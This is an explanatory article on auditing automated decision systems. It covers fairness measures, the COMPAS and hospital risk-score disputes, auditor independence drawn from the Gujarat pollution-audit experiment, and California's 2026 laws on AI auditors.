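# Auditing automated decisions: what independent verification can and cannot establish

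## What it means to audit an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that software makes or substantially shapes. Software approves loan applications, selects taxpayers for examination, directs police attention to particular neighbourhoods and grants or refuses visas, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues note in *Accountable Algorithms*. An employer that uses such software may claim that its screening tool treats men and women alike, or a benefits agency may claim that its fraud detector rarely flags honest people. An algorithmic audit is an independent check of such a claim against stated criteria, using evidence that the auditor has tested. The audited party is the organisation whose system the auditor checks.

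Kroll and colleagues argue that the methods courts and legislators use to oversee human decision-makers often fail on computers, and they ask how anyone would judge the intent of software. A judge can ask a loan officer why she turned someone down, but courts don't know how to question a loan model about its motives, if it has any. An audit therefore has to examine what the system does and how its makers built it.

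### Where the phrase comes from

"Trust, but verify" translates a Russian saying that rhymes in the original, *doveryai, no proveryai*. Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russia, taught it to President Ronald Reagan. According to the Wilson Center's *Reagan's Evolving Views of Russians and their Relevance Today*, an account of a talk she gave, this was just before Reagan's 1986 meeting with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In *Suzanne Rohrbach Massie ’52* (2014), a profile from her old college, Vassar, Massie recalls that the phrase "made quite an impression on Gorbachev". The saying may not be old, though she and Reagan both called it that. Vladimir Dal's huge nineteenth-century collection of Russian proverbs has nothing like it, and *Pravda* ran a version in 1938 as advice on how the Communist Party should supervise its own officials.

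Reagan famously used the maxim "trust, but verify" on 8 December 1987, when he and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev joked that Reagan repeated it at every meeting. The inspection terms Reagan described next, in *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Reagan, 1987), matter more for auditing. The treaty allowed each side's inspectors to live on the other's territory and provided for several other forms of on-site inspection. The inspectors also had something definite to check, since the Soviet side was giving up more than 1,500 deployed warheads and the American side some 400. A government that can station its own inspectors beside the other side's missiles has much less need to rely on the other side's assurances.

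"Trust But Verify: A Guide to Algorithms and the Law", a 2017 article by Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll, argues that disclosing source code often fails to establish how a system behaves. The title borrows a phrase Ronald Reagan used about arms control, but a claim such as "our hiring tool is fair" is harder to check than a count of missiles. To check such claims, auditors have borrowed from two older practices that are both called auditing but have little else in common.

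### The accountant's audit

Suppose a wholesaler tells its bank that customers owe it £10 million. This is management's claim. The criteria are the accounting rules, which determine, for instance, whether a debt two years overdue still counts at full value. The auditor's evidence starts with the ledger and the invoices. Management could have invented both, so she also writes to the customers to ask what they owe.

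She can't write to all of them, so she samples. If she draws 60 entries at random and finds every one correct, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries in the ledger are wrong. This is because if 5% were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct entries in a row would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or a little under 0.05. She still can't conclude that every entry is correct.

Auditors call a misstatement material if it is large enough that it could change a reader's decision. If an auditor sets the materiality threshold at £500,000, a £300 error in one invoice will not change her opinion, but a hundred thousand such errors in the same direction would.

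Finally, the auditor writes an opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1000* requires them to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The IAASB, the international board that writes auditing and assurance standards, also recognises limited assurance, which takes less work and offers less confidence. The wording of the opinion usually shows which kind a reader is getting. For reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the accounts are right in all material respects, while for limited assurance she states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that they are wrong.

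The audit is for the bank, which can't inspect the ledger itself, while the wholesaler has an interest in reporting a large number. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes auditors as gatekeepers who protect investors. Independence is therefore part of the auditor's job. The notice of the PCAOB standard in the Federal Register (2024) lists it among the auditor's general responsibilities, along with competence and professional skepticism.

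An audit doesn't have to be about money. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022) covers claims other than historical accounts, and an auditor could use it for a claim about software. The ICAEW, an accountancy institute in England and Wales, lists what any such engagement needs: a relationship among three parties (the one that answers for the subject matter, the auditor and the reader), an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report. ICAEW's *The five elements* also requires that the subject matter be identifiable and that different people be able to measure it consistently against the criteria, which is a demanding condition. The claim "We use AI responsibly" is too vague to meet it, whatever the decisions themselves show.

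### Matched testers

In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development wanted to know how often landlords discriminated by race, which landlords were unlikely to reveal if asked. Their work led to the audit study, a field experiment in which researchers send out applicants who are alike in every relevant respect but differ in one trait that should not affect the decision, such as race.

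*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes two forms of audit. In one, the correspondence test, researchers write equivalent résumés that differ only in a cue such as the name, "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and toss a coin to decide which employer receives which. If 500 résumés of each kind drew 60 replies for Emily and 35 for Lakisha, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred such experiments. Because the coin toss made the name independent of the employer, the name is the remaining explanation. Researchers keep the arithmetic simple because audit studies often end up in court, where a judge has to be able to follow them.

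The other form of audit sends people in person to ask about a job, a flat or a mortgage. It can detect face-to-face discrimination, but its results are harder to interpret because two testers always differ in more than race or sex. The testers also know what the study is meant to detect, and may behave in ways that help produce it.

Both forms deceive the people they study and waste their time. Researchers don't ask for consent, because a landlord who knew about the test would behave well during it. Scholars have mostly accepted this where the question is important enough, but the exemption from consent has limits. Sandvig and colleagues describe a Columbia business professor who sent New York restaurants invented complaints of food poisoning in 2001 to study customer service. Two dozen restaurant owners sued him and the university.

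In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the audit method to internet platforms and described five designs. Researchers could read the platform's code, survey its users, send it automated queries ("scraping"), impersonate users with software ("sock puppets"), or recruit real people as testers. They considered the last design the most promising, partly because hiring people to use a website seemed less likely to break US computer-crime law than writing a program to do the same thing.

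An online audit can be an investigation of one company, such as a search engine with most of a national market, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. Sandvig and colleagues expected such audits to be adversarial and to provoke organised opposition from their targets, especially the guilty ones. They also admitted that they were stretching the word "audit", but the term stuck. By 2021 there was enough work of this kind for two reviews, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) and *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021).

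An auditor with an employer's records can describe what happened to every real applicant last year. But if women did worse, she may not be able to tell from the records alone whether the tool penalised them for being women or for something else that differed between the groups. A tester with matched résumés can isolate the effect of sex without the employer's cooperation, but her finding covers only the applicants she made up, who may not resemble real ones.

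### Transparency, explanation and the developer's own tests

Transparency means that an organisation discloses how its system works. An early case is SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. Travel agents used it to book most airlines, and American's staff noticed that they tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so American adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this was the competitive reason for having built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board responded with a rule entitling anyone who asked to the ranking criteria and their weights. Somebody still had to check whether the screens followed the disclosed formula, and which airlines' flights ranked first when they did.

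An explanation accounts for a single decision. A bank may truthfully tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low, and she may be able to use that to correct an error or contest the outcome. But the explanation doesn't show whether the bank rejects one group twice as often as another, because a pattern across thousands of applicants isn't visible in any one explanation.

Developers also test their own systems, often thoroughly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a team trains a model on historical data and, before release, scores it on examples held back from training. This can catch many problems, but it tests the model before it is exposed to real users and changing data. It also often tests the model alone, when the decision also depends on the data fed into the model and the staff who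 act on its output. Vadlamani and colleagues count a company's internal teams among its auditors, and such teams usually see more than anyone else can. But they can't provide the independent check that a reader who already doubts the company wants.

### Levels of access and basic measures

How much an auditor can establish depends heavily on what she can see. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and observe outputs, such as the scores for 1,000 invented applications. With white-box access, she can also inspect the code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations. In a simple scoring model with 20 weights, she could read off that a certain postcode lowers an applicant's score by three points. Grey-box access lies in between. She might get the documentation and a log of 10,000 past decisions, but not the model itself. In Vadlamani and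 colleagues' scheme, outside researchers and ordinary users typically have black-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access.

The basic measures of how a system treats groups need only arithmetic. Say 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 50 of the men and 30 of the women on to interview. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, so it is 50% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, which gives women 30/50, or 0.6. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and this tool falls well short. (New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on impact ratios too.)

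The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average outcomes under the same system. For the screening tool, it is 20 percentage points. The gap can also be calculated for scores. If men average 62 points and women 55, the gap is 7 points.

The impact ratio and the percentage-point gap can give different impressions of the same tool. A tool that selects 90% of one group and 75% of another has an impact ratio of 0.83 and passes the four-fifths rule, despite a gap of 15 points. A tool that selects 2% and 1% fails with a ratio of 0.5, though the gap is only one point. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. With five applicants in each group, selecting three from one and two from the other gives a ratio of 0.67, and selecting one more from the second group would raise it to 1. The four-fifths rule is therefore better used to flag tools for closer investigation than to reach a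 final judgment about them.

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were correct. The false positive rate takes correctness into account by measuring the share of people without a property whom the system flags as having it. If a fraud detector examines 1,000 honest claimants and flags 50, its false positive rate is 5%. To calculate this, the auditor has to know who was honest, and often nobody does. For example, a lender that turns down an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid.

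### What does not carry over from accounting

Automated decisions have no equivalent of accounting's generally accepted principles. Under those principles, two competent auditors with the same books should reach roughly the same view of them, and they can refer to shared rules when they disagree. Regulators have set a few thresholds, such as the four-fifths rule, but Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much AI safety work is still based on the assumption that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

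US criminal courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, argued that the tool's false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

Both claims can be true, because a tool's flags can be equally predictive in two groups while its false positive rates differ. Suppose a tool flags 75 of the 100 people in one group and 25 of the 100 in another. In each group, 60% of the flagged people reoffend (45 of 75 and 15 of 25), as do 20% of the unflagged (5 of 25 and 15 of 75). Yet the tool flags 30 of the 50 people in the first group who never reoffend, a false positive rate of 60%, and 10 of the 70 in the second, about 14%. Vadlamani and colleagues report that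 an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed both ProPublica's claim and Northpointe's. An auditor who hasn't fixed the criterion in advance can therefore honestly reach either conclusion, and so can an audited party that gets to pick the criterion afterwards.

A decision system also differs from a company's accounts because it can keep changing, while last year's accounts describe a period that is over. Its owner may retrain it the week after the audit. Even if the code stays the same, the people applying may change, or they may learn what the system rewards and adapt. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that auditing should be continuous, with the auditor repeatedly estimating the risk that a deployed system has broken a stated constraint. That seems right for systems that change often, but it requires access that few outsiders have and a constraint that somebody has already stated.

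A decision system can also have far more possible inputs than an auditor can test. An auditor can learn something about a whole ledger from 60 random entries because the ledger is a finite list and every entry had the same chance of being drawn. But an application form with just thirty yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion different applicants. Ten thousand test applications would cover about one in a hundred thousand of those, and if the form has a free-text box, the possibilities can't usefully be counted. An auditor with access to the records can still draw a random sample of last year's cases and apply the same statistics, but the results hold only for people like last year's applicants. Rare combinations may never turn up in the sample, and Sandvig and colleagues warn that some systems may misbehave only with a particular set of data. The auditor therefore has to state which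 cases the opinion covers, whether those are last year's applicants or ten thousand invented ones, and can give no assurance about others.

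## Turning a claim about a system into something that can be checked

An auditor can check only the claim she is given, and the same records can support one claim but contradict another that sounds similar. Suppose a benefits agency claims that its fraud detector rarely flags honest people. Last year the detector screened 10,000 claimants, 9,800 of them honest, and flagged 490 honest claimants and 150 dishonest ones. That is 5% of the honest claimants, which seems consistent with the agency's claim. But 77% of the 640 people flagged were honest. An auditor could truthfully report either percentage, though the agency would much prefer the 5% because it makes the detector look more accurate.

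To prevent this, somebody has to settle the criteria first. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions, definite enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each from evidence she can obtain. All six authors are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits. The paper takes its list of what makes criteria suitable from the assurance standard ISAE 3000: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. Neutrality is hard to secure if the agency already knows its results when it words the criteria.

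### The parts of a checkable claim

A checkable claim names the decision, the people it affects, the measure, the threshold and the period.

It can be unclear which decision to audit. A hiring tool may score applicants before a recruiter chooses whom to interview and a manager chooses whom to hire, and women may do well at one stage and badly at another. Lam and colleagues therefore ask a company to justify its choice of favourable outcome. They also imagine a tool that rejects nobody but splits its list of candidates into pages, so that recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. For that tool, the decision worth auditing is who gets onto the first page.

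The affected population is everyone the system makes that decision about. An agency that reports only on people still receiving benefits leaves out those whose payments it stopped, who are the most likely to have a complaint.

The measure has to include a way of finding out whether a claimant is honest. If the agency investigates only the people its detector flags, it learns almost nothing about the rest. The claim might therefore include a rule that caseworkers check a random sample of flagged and unflagged files, and count a claimant as honest if they find no overpayment above £50.

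The threshold is the number that separates a pass from a fail. The period covers both when the system made the decisions and how long the auditor waits to see their outcomes.

The agency's claim might then read: "Of the people who claimed housing benefit in 2025 and whose claims were correct, the detector referred no more than 5% for investigation." This is much narrower than the original claim. Neither this claim nor the auditor's opinion on it would cover whether the detector treats men and women alike, or how it behaves in 2026.

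### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica had to make all of these choices when it examined COMPAS in 2016, and critics attacked several of them. The dispute is still the standard example of how the choice of measure can determine a result.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to obtain scores for all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people with pretrial assessments. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, which produced errors in about 4% of a random sample of 400.

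COMPAS gives each person a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low". ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide told users that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and left out traffic tickets. These are its counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
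|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher scorers arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a score above "low" (805 of 1,795 against 349 of 1,488). The last row of the table supports Northpointe's reply that a given score meant a similar risk in both groups. Roughly six in ten defendants with a score above "low" were arrested again, whatever their race.

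Some critics also thought ProPublica's threshold was too low. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores, those of 8 or above, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap between the two rates shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, while their ratio grew from about two to about three.

The two-year follow-up period also caused trouble. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended one of the newsroom's analyses on the ground that it had included only people with two years of records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied this rule unevenly. Its records ended in April 2016, so it could follow someone scored in December 2014 for only 16 months. ProPublica kept that person in the data if the police arrested him again, but dropped him if they didn't. This raised the apparent reoffending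 rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The false positive rates hardly changed, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. But the mistake affected Northpointe's measure, the share of higher scorers who reoffended.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. For any group:

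FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and FPR is the false positive rate.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1−FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so if 60% of flags are correct, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

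A tool can have the same PPV (0.6) and FNR (0.35) in two groups of 1,000 people but different false positive rates. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 217 of the other 500, a false positive rate of about 0.43. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, it correctly flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, a rate of about 0.29. This result doesn't depend on race or on how the tool works. If the PPVs are equal, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups unless the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

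In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some imbalance was therefore unavoidable once the PPVs were similar, but a developer can't explain the full 21-point gap in false positive rates by citing the formula alone. In the example above, where the false negative rates are equal, the gap is 14 points. COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

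Chouldechova describes several ways to trade the measures against each other. A developer could keep the PPVs equal and also equalise the false positive rates, but COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. The developer could instead equalise the false negative rates and accept unequal false positive rates. A third option is to let the PPVs differ somewhat, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. She thinks allowing this difference may be preferable in at least some cases. Even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates.

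The best trade-off depends on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose a court added a year to the sentence of everyone COMPAS scored above "low". Among defendants who were never arrested again, Black defendants would serve an average of about 2.6 months longer than white defendants (12 months times the 21-point gap in false positive rates). If a high score instead brought drug treatment or help with housing, the people with most reason to complain would be those the tool wrongly scored low.

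Later researchers have found further conflicts of this kind, and some ways to reduce them. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates. A tool can achieve both only if the base rates are equal or its decisions are random. But the trade-off can be small in practice. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concerns RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons. The researchers searched simple scoring models whose objective was within 1% of the best, and found one whose error rates differed by at most 5% between any two subgroups on the test data. An auditor can therefore reasonably ask a developer whether it looked for a nearly equivalent model with a smaller gap.

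### Choosing what the score should predict

Both sides in 2016 treated a new arrest as a new offence, though Chouldechova warned that the two are different. In the FBI figures she cites, police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest had probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the base rates of 51% and 39% partly measure policing, and error rates calculated from arrests are misleading too.

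In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) trained their own models on COMPAS data because COMPAS is a trade secret. They adjusted one model until it rated Black defendants and everyone else as low-risk at nearly equal rates. Its accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. They argue that this is not a real loss, because the model became worse only at predicting a biased outcome. They may be right, but as they acknowledge, there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Judged by the same arrest records, the adjustment, which was intended to make the model fairer to Black defendants, increased the number of them wrongly rated as high-risk from 107 to 250.

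In medicine, researchers can sometimes observe both the outcome that is convenient to measure and the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that US health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what its maker had trained it to predict and what happened to the patients.

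The maker had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending, as was common in the industry. Spending is a plausible stand-in for need because sicker patients generally cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including practical barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, the algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

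Suppose the hospital had hired an auditor to check whether the score predicted costs equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Because these differences are only 3% and 4%, the auditor would have had good grounds to pass the system. She could also have confirmed that the algorithm didn't use race as an input. Both findings would have been true even though sicker Black patients were losing places to healthier white patients.

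To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% came from this simulation, not from a working model. When the researchers trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted total costs and 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic conditions.

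The maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health and cost. Under the original target, Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%.

Other researchers have since found similar problems with stand-ins. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Compared with a standard that also counted blood tests, the model underestimated risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it took race into account. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returns to the hospital data and shows that a developer who has only a stand-in to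 train on can sometimes make a model both more accurate and more equitable by removing predictors, because some may be more closely related to spending than to illness. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model with the most predictors is the best one.

### Who should set the criterion

Choosing between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's involves deciding which mistakes matter most and who should bear them. One objection to algorithmic audits is that this is a political choice, which auditors have no mandate to make. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Even the target can be disputed. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), which also uses the hospital data, raises the question of how to weigh a high false positive rate for one target against a low rate for another when nobody is sure which target is correct.

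The usual reply is that a legislature, or whoever commissions the audit, can set the criterion beforehand. For example, New York City's law on hiring tools specifies impact ratios, so an auditor there doesn't have to decide whether error rates would be a fairer measure.

The reply is partly right, but a law rarely settles everything. When Lam and colleagues turned the New York law into criteria, they left individual auditors to judge whether a company was right to count, for example, interviews rather than hires as the favourable outcome. They also added requirements that the law doesn't contain, such as a risk assessment and a named party accountable for bias. These are sensible, but auditors chose them, not the city council. Lam and colleagues also warn that companies may try to shape auditing standards to suit themselves.

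A legislature can also choose a bad measure. The health score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined would have passed a rule requiring such scores to predict costs equally well for every race. An auditor bound by that rule has to apply it, but she can still state what the score predicts and what the hospital uses it for. If she publishes the four counts for each group, as ProPublica did, readers who prefer a different measure can calculate it themselves.

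## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

An auditor can publish those counts only if she has access to them and nobody can stop her. Both conditions depend largely on who she works for, and the people with the best access to a system often have the least freedom to describe it.

| Auditor | What she can usually see | Who pays | Who can suppress the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Almost everything, including abandoned versions and the staff who built them | The audited party | The audited party |
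| Auditor hired by the audited party | Whatever the contract allows | The audited party | The audited party, if the contract lets it veto publication |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | The regulator, or the government above it |
| Outside researcher or journalist | Public records and the system's outputs, occasionally internal data | A university, charity or newsroom | Her editor or funder, though the audited party can cut off her access |

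ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public records request, so Northpointe had no say in what ProPublica published. A reporter can't make such a request to a private employer, and a company that dislikes outside testing can close the accounts researchers use to do it. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* quotes a 2025 expert report's finding that AI companies "disincentivize safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers".

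A regulator can demand records but rarely has the staff to examine every system. The pollution board in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, oversees about 20,000 plants. Regulators in this position often rely on private auditors, who nearly always work for the company they are checking.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen's other clients then left, which should be a warning to any auditor. But the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because they worry about how few would remain. He notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000.

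In 2002, Congress responded to the accounting scandals by putting auditors under the oversight of the PCAOB. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to grade bundles of loans, and if an analyst refused to give a bundle the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

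Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits that comes close to one nobody can run on the financial crisis, which would be to repeat it with investors paying for all the ratings.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board. As formal safeguards, the board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

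Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Evidently, many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

Working with the board, the researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced and measuring the same pollutants in the same places,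 usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors.

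The back-checks showed that auditors under the old system were inventing readings. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. They placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. They gave readings just below the limit to some very clean plants as well as dirty ones, probably because writing down a number was cheaper than measuring.

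Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the change came from their incentives, not from better auditors joining the new system. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants just below the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

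About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre for biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, which averaged 191 at the plants against a limit of 30. The estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

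But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board set penalties. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly.

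The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to an auditor even with back-checks. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

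### How far the result transfers to software

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, though they believe auditors have poor incentives to tell the truth in every market of this kind. A firm that audits hiring tools has a similar reason to please the employers that pay it. The remedy is harder to copy, mainly because of the back-checks.

Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.83. A second auditor could recalculate it from the same file in an afternoon, but if the employer left some rejected women out of the file, both would get 0.83. In the Gujarat back-checks, engineering colleges avoided this problem by taking their own samples from the chimney. For software, the second auditor would have to extract the records from the employer's system herself, before the employer changed the tool. Half the Gujarat back-checks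 took place more than ten days after the audit visit, and an employer could change its tool in that time.

The colleges and the auditors also agreed on what to measure and how, but auditors of a risk score may disagree about this, as the COMPAS dispute showed. If they do, a bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might encourage each to choose the measure it expects the other to choose, even if that measure is a poor one.

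Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable. In the first year of the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, 42 firms audited plants, and each visit took about a day. But an auditor may need months to understand a large decision system, and few firms may be able to do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to learn a client's books, and longer assignments would also make sense for complicated software.

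The Gujarat system would suit a narrow claim, such as the reworded claim about the benefits agency's fraud detector. A state auditor's office could assign the audit firm, pay it from a central fund, and have other caseworkers re-examine a random fifth of the files.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may conduct AI audits. A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes them as the first such laws in the United States. Neither law requires companies to have an AI audit.

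From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone in California who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their procedures when they register and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

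The law bars an auditor from taking a job if she has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably cast doubt on her objectivity. She can't evaluate her own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility at the client for its subject within the previous 12 months. An engineer who ran a company's screening tool in March therefore couldn't help audit it in October.

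Her report has to include:

- its scope and objectives
- the results and supporting documentation
- remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its own safety standards
- the limitations of the audit
- a signed and dated compliance statement.

California's requirements are sensible, but Gujarat's old system also had certification and penalties for false reports, and auditors still invented readings. California's rules may have the same weakness as long as companies choose and pay their auditors.

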